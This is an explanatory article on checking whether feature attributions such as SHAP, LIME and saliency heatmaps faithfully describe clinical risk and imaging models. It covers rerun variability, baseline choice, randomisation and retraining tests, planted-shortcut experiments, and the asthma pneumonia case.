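*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that SHAP can highlight different features when it is rerun on the same prediction. In one example, a model confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk. One run ranked the size of the loan, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, the current account and credit history highest. Each run used 100 background records, the number that SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. The paper reports such changes across several datasets, including one with 392 patients in a diabetes study, and they occurred even when predictions were confident.

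In the combination model, the variation comes from which background patients are sampled. Under marginal replacement, the credit for breathing is 20 times the share of background patients who have neither sign. That share is 45% on the ward, which gives +9, but a random sample of 100 patients might include 40 or 50 of them, which gives +8 or +10. A one-point shift hardly matters with two features, but with dozens of features whose attributions lie close together, it can replace everything on a three-line display.

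Clinicians read attributions as a ranked list, so the comparison should use the ranking. Hwang and colleagues found that the overall distance between two sets of attributions can be small even when the top features differ, so they also measured the overlap between the top three. Larger background samples make attributions more stable, and Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 records.

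Some remedies only hide the problem. Fixing the random seed makes the screen show the same list each time, but that list is still one arbitrary draw. Another common shortcut is to replace the background data with a few cluster centres, each an average of similar patients. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but the attributions could differ sharply from those based on the full background data.

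TreeSHAP doesn't use sampling. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran it ten times on the same input and got no variation. A tree model explained with TreeSHAP will therefore pass this check automatically, but its explanations could still depend on impossible patients or a bad baseline.

The variation between reruns is also the baseline for every later check. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared the effect of grouping age into bands with that of rerunning the explanation. In most settings, grouping changed LIME's attributions less than rerunning did, but LIME may still be sensitive to grouping. Its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, so noise may have hidden a real effect.

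Many heatmap methods have no random step, so the equivalent check is to change the image slightly in ways that shouldn't matter. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, did this at the US Food and Drug Administration with 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The model's accuracy stayed stable, but the heatmaps changed noticeably. Lago and colleagues regard consistency as the first thing to check. However, a changed heatmap isn't always the method's fault, because a network can use different cues to find the same lesion after a rotation, and a correct heatmap would then change too.

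### Change the baseline or the background patients

The next check is to repeat the explanation with another equally defensible reference. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the reference for integrated gradients from all zeros to the average record reversed the sign of the attributions for most features of the same input.

An attribution that changes with the baseline is not necessarily wrong. Suppose a respiratory ward uses its own patients as background data. All of them breathe fast, and 90% have raised lactate. For the combination model, marginal replacement now gives breathing 0 and lactate −2. These values are correct for a comparison with other patients on the ward, where fast breathing can't set anyone apart. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that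 their attributions hold regardless of it.

A bedside display fails this check if its top feature changes between references that the hospital has no clinical reason to choose between, such as last year's admissions and this year's, or if nobody can say who the reference patients are. The reference can be very different from the clinic's usual patients, and a clinician may not realize it. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026), for example, used a dataset of 615 records, 540 of them from blood donors without confirmed disease. To balance the groups, the study added artificial patients made by blending real ones, and LIME used the enlarged training set as its reference. The published group sizes imply that roughly 1,200 of the 1,700 records in that set were artificial and that only 60 came from real people with liver disease.

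### Compare marginal and conditional attributions

Marginal and conditional replacement give the same attributions when the features are independent, so a large gap between them is a sign that correlations affect the result. Lactate fails this check in the combination model because it lowers the risk under marginal replacement (−1) and raises it under conditional replacement (+3). A display that uses blue for features that lower the risk and red for those that raise it would show lactate in a different color depending on the replacement method, even though the forecast is the same.

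The gap doesn't show which version is at fault. In the lactate-only model, the gap arose because conditional replacement credited a feature the model doesn't use. In the combination model, much of the gap comes from a rare combination that marginal replacement makes common. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the records the software created and the model's forecasts for them.

### Measure how far the copies lie from real patients

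Some perturbed copies break simple rules, and a developer can count those with, for example, a diastolic pressure above the systolic pressure or a pregnancy in a man. For each remaining copy, the developer can measure the distance to the most similar real patient, with each feature scaled by its usual spread. Repeating the calculation for real patients left out of the comparison set gives the normal range. If many copies are further from their closest match than nearly all of these patients are from theirs, the attributions depend on extrapolation. Distances become less informative as the number of features grows, because every patient then differs from every other in some respect.

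The predictions for the copies are often more revealing. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, examined a model of house prices in Boston. It valued one house at $6,000, close to the actual $8,800, but SHAP gave the local tax rate an attribution of $448,000. Some of the predictions used to calculate that attribution were as low as minus a million dollars. The model, a linear regression with interaction terms, had the best fit on the test data of the three they examined, yet it predicted unrealistic prices for the artificial houses. The attributions for their random forest were little affected.

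Risk models rarely give such a clear warning, because a probability stays between 0 and 100% even for an implausible patient, and a forest can only average outcomes in its training data. Hooker and Mentch's forests distorted the ranking of features without producing any impossible predictions. Developers should therefore compare the whole distribution of forecasts for the copies with that for real patients, preferably in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. In the combination model, 10% of real fast-breathing patients get a forecast of 45%, compared with 50% of the marginal copies that keep only the fast breathing.

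### Use values from real, closely matched patients

If the copies turn out to be unrealistic, one can use Cohort Shapley, which doesn't create any records. It finds the forecast with only breathing known by averaging the model's forecasts for real patients whose breathing resembles this patient's.

*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) illustrates the difference with a function of three yes-or-no features that is zero for all but one combination. If all eight combinations are equally common, a case with "no" for all three features gets attributions of −1/12, −1/12 and +1/24. If the combination with the nonzero value can't occur, cohort Shapley gives zero to every feature, because the function is zero for every case that exists. A method that mixes values from different records could still create the impossible combination and divide credit among the features based on the function's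 value there.

For the lactate patient, cohort Shapley with exact matches gives the same attributions as conditional replacement. It therefore also assigns credit to breathing when the model uses only lactate, and does not solve the problems of conditional replacement.

A simpler test checks a single highlight using matched patients, who are real patients resembling this one in everything except the highlighted feature. The tester copies their values for that feature into the record and reruns the model. The highlight fails if the forecast hardly moves. For the combination model, the match for breathing is an uncommon but real patient with raised lactate and normal breathing. The forecast stays at 25, so a nurse who recounts the breaths and corrects the record will see no change, even though the display shows +9 or +5 for breathing.

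Before dismissing a highlight on this evidence, one should also replace related features in pairs. If a model predicts a higher risk when either of two signs is present, and a patient has both, removing one does not change the prediction, even though it depends on both.

### Redraw the feature and test the shift

Swapping in a few matched values leaves open how large a shift has to be before it counts. The conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues developed, sets a threshold. In its original form it asks whether a feature carries information about the outcome that the other features don't. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, adapted it to a model's output for one person. When every other feature is known, a version for a feature said to raise the risk works like this:

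1. Keep the patient's other values, and draw a new value for the highlighted feature from its conditional distribution, meaning the values it takes in patients who share the rest.
2. Run the model on the new record, and repeat the draw $K$ times, say 99.
3. Count the redraws with a forecast at least as high as the patient's own, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such redraws}}{K + 1}$$

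If the patient's own value were another draw from that distribution, the original forecast would be one of 100 interchangeable results, and a $p$ of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time.

Breathing fails this test in the combination model, where all 99 redraws give 25 again and $p$ is 1. But lactate also fails in the lactate-only model, even though that forecast depends only on lactate. Since 90% of fast-breathing patients have raised lactate, about 90% of the redraws also give 25, and $p$ is around 0.9. The test detects only values that are unusual given the rest of the record, so it is weak for strongly correlated features, and a high $p$ doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

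The result also depends on which features stay fixed. Teneggi and colleagues allow any set. If that set leaves out lactate, even the lactate-only model seems to respond to breathing, because 90% of fast-breathing patients get a forecast of 25, compared with 50% of all patients. Testing whether the model itself uses breathing requires keeping all the other features fixed.

The test adds a cut-off, which Shapley values alone lack. Teneggi and colleagues imagine a patient for whom weight has the largest Shapley value (0.35), followed by age (0.30), height (0.20) and blood pressure (0.15). Showing only weight would leave out a lot, and showing all four would tell the clinician little about what drove the forecast. Teneggi and colleagues also prove that each difference in the Shapley sum limits how small or how large the expected $p$ of the matching test can be, so the two approaches are related.

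The cut-off requires an estimate of the conditional distribution, and a poor estimate can make an irrelevant feature pass. Testing many features also produces false alarms. For a model with 58 features, such as the fall-risk model mentioned earlier, a threshold of 0.05 could let about three irrelevant features per patient pass by chance.

### When methods or models disagree

Developers often run two attribution methods and compare the lists. Krishna and colleagues named the result the disagreement problem in 2022. According to Sarpong and Commey, they compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.)

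In the recent hepatitis study, Alalawi compared the top five features from SHAP and LIME for five models and four patient groups. The lists shared between one and four features. Two random lists of five from the 12 available features would share about two on average, so the logistic regression's average of 2.5 is barely better than chance. However, the SHAP lists were averaged over many patients while the LIME lists described one patient each, so the lists could have differed even if both methods were perfect.

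The same difficulty affects most comparisons between methods. Two methods that use different baselines or copies measure different things, and Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which is correct. A comparison becomes informative when the developer changes one choice at a time. If SHAP and LIME still disagree when both use the same reference patient, the cause must be how they make or weight their copies.

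Equally accurate models can also have different feature attributions for the same prediction. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP values wherever all five predicted the same class. Of the 93,510 pairwise comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, and 76.8% differed in at least one of the top three features. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

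Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, since a plain logistic regression can't represent interactions between features. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the model's effect, because TreeSHAP explained the trees and Kernel SHAP explained the regression, and the two can differ in how they replace missing features. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Predicting the same class is also a loose standard, because forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as "yes".

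A follow-up experiment found a correlation of exactly 1 between XGBoost models (a popular kind of tree model) trained with different seeds, and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The seeds probably changed nothing, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the perfect correlation is little evidence of how much retraining normally matters. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.552.

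Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources of variation by changing the training seed and the explanation seed in turn. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation on small datasets, and less on large ones. A hospital with a few hundred local records should therefore first check how much the attributions change when the model is retrained. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models under controlled random changes, then reporting how much each attribution varies and how often each feature reaches the top of the list. Patients on whom the models disagree strongly should count as uncertain cases and should not be given a single unqualified explanation.

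Lists from different models can disagree and still each be true of its own model. The lactate-only and combination models both give the patient 25%, but they compute it differently. The disagreement undermines the step from "this model used breathing" to "breathing matters in this patient". The clinicians in Queensland were mostly untroubled by conflicting lists, but anyone using a list to choose the next examination should care whether another good model would have produced a different list.

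### Why agreement is not proof

Alalawi argues that an explanation is trustworthy only if it holds when the model changes, and that strong agreement between models gives clinicians more reason to believe a feature matters. The explanations for the three tree-based models had rank correlations of 0.923 to 0.958 with one another, while all other pairs ranged from 0.517 to 0.699. But the tree models were trained on the same few patients with liver disease, plus the same kind of artificial patients, and their explanations were produced by the same program. If the sick patients' blood samples had come from a laboratory whose readings for one enzyme were too high, all three models would have learned to rely on that enzyme, and their explanations would have agreed.

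Different attribution methods can share an error too. Suppose SHAP and LIME both compare the lactate patient with someone who has neither sign. For the combination model, SHAP gives lactate 0 and breathing +20. If LIME counts its four copies equally, its coefficient for lactate is ½(25 + 25) − ½(45 + 5) = 0, and for breathing it is ½(25 + 45) − ½(25 + 5) = 20. Both methods attribute the entire rise to breathing, even though returning breathing to normal would not change this patient's forecast. They agree because both depend on the model's forecast of 45 for a patient with fast breathing and normal lactate.

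A check can have the same flaw as the method it is checking. An occlusion heatmap comes from greying out patches of an X-ray, and a developer might test it by greying out the coloured areas and seeing whether the score falls again. If the network reacts to grey squares because it never saw any in training, the heatmap will pass for the wrong reason. Sarpong and Commey report another research group's similar finding that a model's poor performance on unrealistic inputs can entirely account for an attribution's apparent success in such tests.

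Thackshanaramana's reliability score has the same limit. It averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations for one case. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they scored below 0.5. A low score is a useful warning that a highlight may change with the model, but the score predicts only whether another model will agree. Testing whether the explanations are right requires a model already known to rely on particular features, for instance because someone built in that reliance.

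## Testing attributions on models whose behaviour is known

For most risk models, nobody knows what the correct attributions are. People therefore tend to judge attributions by whether they make medical sense, which can lead them to accept wrong ones and reject correct ones.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers trained neural networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues found that some of these networks relied on the letter R that marks the right side of the image, as Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) recount in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*. A heatmap that highlights the R describes such a network correctly, even though it looks like a faulty explanation. One that highlighted the lungs would look reassuring but hide the problem. The same review mentions a model of deaths in hospital for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor.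 An attribution that ranked the visit first would look absurd, but it would help clinicians see that the forecasts could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

To test whether an attribution method can be trusted with such cases, researchers need a model whose behaviour they already know. They can destroy what a network has learned and check whether the heatmap changes, or make a model depend on a chosen cue and check whether the method identifies it.

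### Randomise the model's weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a heatmap that stays the same did not depend on what the network had learned.

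Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from both failing methods stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird in the photograph was still visible. The method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the outlines of the picture remain visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

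In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. The networks reproduced more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap stays the same when a model is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation did change in this test, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without using any model. People expect the important parts of an image to lie along its outlines, which may be why such heatmaps convince them.

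The result of the randomisation test depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so this test gave no reason to prefer either. When a picture contains a single object, a method may have little else to highlight, whatever the model's weights are. A hospital should therefore run the test on the kind of images it uses.

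In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms (ECGs), using more than 870,000 recordings from Utrecht. They randomised, step by step, a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For every method, the correlation with the original heatmap fell within the first three steps, as fast as the network's performance. It then settled near zero for most methods, but not for guided backpropagation, plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad had also given the most similar heatmaps across separately trained networks, with an average correlation of 0.82. Its heatmaps still partly resembled the originals after complete randomisation, so some of that similarity across networks probably came from the shape of the heartbeat or the design of the network.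 They randomised only one trained network, so the methods could rank differently for another diagnosis.

SHAP and LIME can pass this test easily because they calculate attributions from the model's outputs, so the attributions change when the outputs do. For example, randomising the combination model from the previous section would replace its +9 for breathing with some other number, and the method would pass even though the +9 was misleading. The test can rule out a method whose attributions don't depend on the model, but it can't show that the remaining methods are right.

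### Remove the top-ranked features and retrain

If an attribution method ranks features correctly, deleting the top ones should hurt the model most. But the model may also react to the deletion itself, as with the grey squares in the previous section. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

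1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

The controls were a random ranking of pixels and a ranking by an edge detector. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 77% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 64%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network had been trained on. Without retraining, that drop would have counted in favour of any method tested.

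With retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, on all three image collections. SmoothGrad was no better, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared (which squares the gradients before averaging them) and VarGrad (which takes their variance), did far better than random.

The objection to ROAR is that the retrained networks aren't the network the attributions explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) instead treats ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

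The lactate-only model shows how far the two can differ. A correct method ranks lactate first. When lactate is removed, the retrained model uses breathing instead. Because the two signs usually occur together, it predicts 23% for patients who breathe fast and 7% for the others, compared with 25% and 5% before. Accuracy falls only slightly, so the correct ranking gets a poor score. If the signs always occurred together, accuracy would not fall at all. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has gone, and they remove features in stages to find the point at which it does. Hospital records contain many redundant features, so ROAR is a poor way to check a bedside display. It would be more useful for deciding which measurements the hospital could stop collecting.

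The scores themselves are also open to doubt. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR and in ROAD, a related procedure that fills the gaps from neighbouring values and needs no retraining. This bias might explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels. It also matters for the ECG study, because Arends and colleagues used a version of ROAD to compare how well the methods found important stretches of the heartbeat.

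### Plant a shortcut and look for it

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it, like the R on the X-rays. Researchers can create one deliberately, confirm that the model relies on it, and then check whether the attributions show it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. Most of the 15 attribution methods put much of their weight on the background. The similarity of their maps to an ideal map, with all the weight on the background, was mostly between 0.44 and 0.70, where 1 means identical.

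VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which did best under ROAR, scored only 0.08 and 0.06. Against a second, more lenient standard, they had the two highest scores, 0.98 and 0.89. But that standard weighted the ideal map by the attributions for the background alone, so a high score mainly means that a method's map stays the same when the animal is added, and is weaker evidence that the map is right.

The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Most noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but the participants did not firmly reject the model. Their median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, on a scale from 1 (definitely not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend).

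These testers could see the background and object to it, but in practice the person inspecting a model rarely knows which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The task for the hand X-rays was to estimate bone age, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the images of children before puberty. They added stripes and a blurred background in the same way.

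They also measured how much each model relied on the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had put in another class and counted how many switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They compared models that relied on the shortcut (more than 85% switched) with normal models (fewer than 10% switched for any of the shortcuts). The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag.

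| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In the table, the heatmaps for models that rely on the tag are similar to the tag-only map, but the heatmaps for models that ignore the tag are nearly as similar, and for gradients on the dog photographs they are more similar. These methods seem to highlight a sharp-edged tag whether or not the model uses it, so a highlighted tag is little evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to researchers who knew it was there.

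When the shortcut is unknown, the inspector may have only images without it. The researchers compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of model on such images and concluded that the methods couldn't conclusively reveal the problem. This evidence is weaker, because for the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the heatmaps differed between the models. It is hard to say whether that difference should have been a warning without knowing how much two normal models differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of comparing explanations from the two kinds of model and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts. But a hospital without a normal model for comparison couldn't use such a difference.

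The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated a dog-breed classifier after seeing its predictions alone, or with SmoothGrad heatmaps or one of two other kinds of explanation. Only the group that had heard about possible shortcuts and used TCAV conclusively rejected the defective model. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance, such as a tag. People who knew about the shortcuts and saw heatmaps still gave the model a median rating of 3.

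Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions on images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the class associated with it, when someone has a particular shortcut in mind. They caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of data, such as time series.

### Compare heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Much of the testing in medical imaging instead checks whether the heatmap falls on the abnormality that a radiologist would mark. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Every method located the abnormality less well than a network trained specifically to do so. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally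 came closest, but all seven did worse than other radiologists who marked the same images.

These scores measure localisation. A low score doesn't show whether the heatmap misrepresents what the network used or the network used something other than the abnormality. For the COVID-19 networks, a heatmap that correctly marked the letter R would have 0% overlap with the pneumonia. A high score is just as ambiguous. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors have already inserted to treat it. The drain runs into the chest close to the trapped air, so a coarse heatmap centred on the drain would cover much of the radiologist's outline. The network would still miss untreated patients, who need the alert most.

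Even a sound network can score badly, because it may need only a short stretch of the lung's edge to make the diagnosis, while the radiologist outlines the whole pocket of air.

Lago and colleagues' framework scores plausibility, meaning agreement with expert knowledge, separately from fidelity, meaning agreement with the model's internal workings. On their synthetic mammograms, where the position of every lesion was certain, heatmaps from Ablation CAM overlapped with the lesions much more than those from Eigen CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records the effect on the prediction, while Eigen CAM summarises the dominant patterns in the network's internal maps. Overlap is the right measure if the heatmap is meant to direct a radiologist's eye to a lesion, although Arun and colleagues' result suggests buying a network trained to find lesions for that purpose.

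### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

The experiments so far cover particular methods and models, mostly with images. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, which applies to SHAP and integrated gradients on patient records too. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's forecast and the reference forecast, as in the earlier examples. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

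Suppose a clinician wants to use an attribution to work out how the forecast would respond to a small change in a feature, for instance whether it would rise or fall. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and the background data include some values outside the small range in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration near the patient and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

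Then any rule for telling two such behaviours apart from the attribution alone satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the other, both in the worst case among all the models the assumptions allow. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which meets the limit exactly, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

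Two models can behave differently near a patient and still give the same attribution. In an invented example, breathing rate is the only feature, and the patient takes 22 breaths a minute and has a forecast of 20%. Half the background patients take 16 breaths and have a forecast of 5%, and the other half take 30 and have a forecast of 15%. Their average forecast is 10%, so every complete method gives breathing rate an attribution of +10 points. The attribution is the same whether the forecast rises or falls by two points per breath around 22, although at 23 breaths one model would predict 22% and the other 18%. The attribution can also change while the model's behaviour near the patient stays the same. If the background patients' forecasts were 25% and 35%, it would be −10 points.

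In this example, the +10 correctly measures how far the patient's forecast is from the average, but it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of changing the patient's breathing rate. Bilodeau and colleagues found similar readings in published research. In one analysis of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

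A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions fail on real models, and this one doesn't apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks on five tables of data and three image collections. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell on average, and whether it changed much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. These results show that the problem also occurs in trained models, not only in functions constructed for a proof. They give no error rate for a hospital's model, because the tables covered subjects such as wine, credit and chess.

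The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then query the model. To find out whether a forecast is sensitive to a feature, one draws $n$ values at random within a distance $\delta$ of the patient's own, runs the model on each, and looks for a change larger than $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, this procedure never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

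$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $L$ = 1, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can act together. For ten features at once, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a risk model that takes milliseconds to run, and most questions on a ward involve only one or two features. For larger changes, the values should again come from closely matched patients.

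### A planted-feature test for a hospital's model

A hospital can combine these ideas to test a supplier's explanation software. Testing on patient records is more complicated than testing with a tag on an X-ray, because the features are correlated and clinicians see a short list instead of a heatmap. In the following protocol, the hospital plants one feature that the model uses and one that it can't use.

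1. Copy real patient records, so that the correlations among the existing features stay realistic. Add a yes-or-no field that could take either value in any patient, such as whether the night team made the referral. Make it more common in some kinds of patients than in others, as real referrals would be.
2. In the copied data, raise the rate of bad outcomes among patients with a "yes", but only if their lactate is normal. The increase should be about as large as the effect of an ordinary clinical feature, because a huge effect would be too easy to find. Train the supplier's type of model on these records.
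3. Add a second field that agrees with the first in, say, 80% of patients. The software accepts this field as an input but discards it before the model runs, so the model can't use it.
4. For each test patient, switch the first field and rerun the model. If the forecast moves by at least five points, it depends on the field. If it moves by less than one point, it doesn't. Leave out the patients in between.
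5. Run the supplier's explanation software with its usual settings, background data and number of lines on the screen.

The detection rate is how often the first field appears on the screen for patients whose forecast depends on it. One false-alarm rate is how often that field appears for patients whose forecast doesn't depend on it, and the other is how often the discarded field appears across all patients.

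A high false-alarm rate for the discarded field points to conditional replacement or a programming error. The first field is the harder test for marginal replacement, which can credit that field in patients whose forecasts don't depend on it, as it did with breathing in the combination model.

Discarding the unused feature before the model runs ensures that the model can't use it. Letting the model train on a random field instead would be simpler, but a feature unrelated to the outcome may still be useful to a model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and reports that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give them credit. For example, room temperature may have no connection with infection, but a model could use it to correct the readings of a skin thermometer. Crediting room temperature would then describe the model accurately, so it would be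 wrong to count the credit as a false alarm.

Suppose the software shows the first field in 85% of dependent forecasts and 15% of the others. If 400 of 1,000 patients have a dependent forecast, the field appears correctly for 340 patients and wrongly for 90, so 79% of its appearances are correct. If only 100 have one, it appears correctly for 85 and wrongly for 135, so only 39% are correct. The hospital should therefore report how common dependent forecasts were along with the detection and false-alarm rates.

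The results also need a control. If the screen shows three of 30 features, a random list would include the first field 10% of the time, whether or not the forecast depended on it. A tougher comparison is a fixed list of the three features that matter most across all patients, which takes almost no computation. If the software hardly beats that list, it adds little information about the individual patient. Repeating the procedure with several trained models, as Hooker and colleagues did, shows how much the rates vary.

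Like ROAR, the protocol has the weakness that it tests a different model from the one used on the ward. Good rates show that the software works with this type of model and these patients, but not that every highlight on the live system is right. A closer test leaves the live model unchanged and adds a known amount to its forecast, for example five points when the planted field is "yes" and lactate is normal. This requires no retraining, and the correct answer for the planted field is known exactly. Because the added rule is simpler than anything a model would learn, software that fails this test should be rejected, and software that passes still needs the full test.

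## Testing whether changing the feature would change the patient's outcome

The tests so far compare an attribution with the model. Attribution software can pass all of them, and a clinician who acts on the features it highlights can still harm the patient. The best-known example is a pneumonia model from the 1990s in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

### Asthma in the pneumonia model

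The developers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues report that one method produced a readable rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

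Suppose a display had listed asthma as a factor that lowered a patient's risk. That would have been true of the model and of past patients. One could even argue that asthma caused the lower death rate, since it was the reason these patients received intensive care. But a doctor who used the forecast to send the patient home would have removed the care that kept the risk low. Patients with asthma did well when doctors treated them as high-risk, and that doesn't show they would do well at home. A causal claim therefore has to state what changes and what stays the same.

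Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use, because an insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the care they usually get. But he says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

The neural network in the 1990s project ranked patients by risk better than logistic regression on one dataset, scoring 0.86 against 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still decided not to use it on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the network had learned. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Most clinicians would question a protective effect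 of asthma, but a small negative bar beside "history of chest pain" is easier to overlook.

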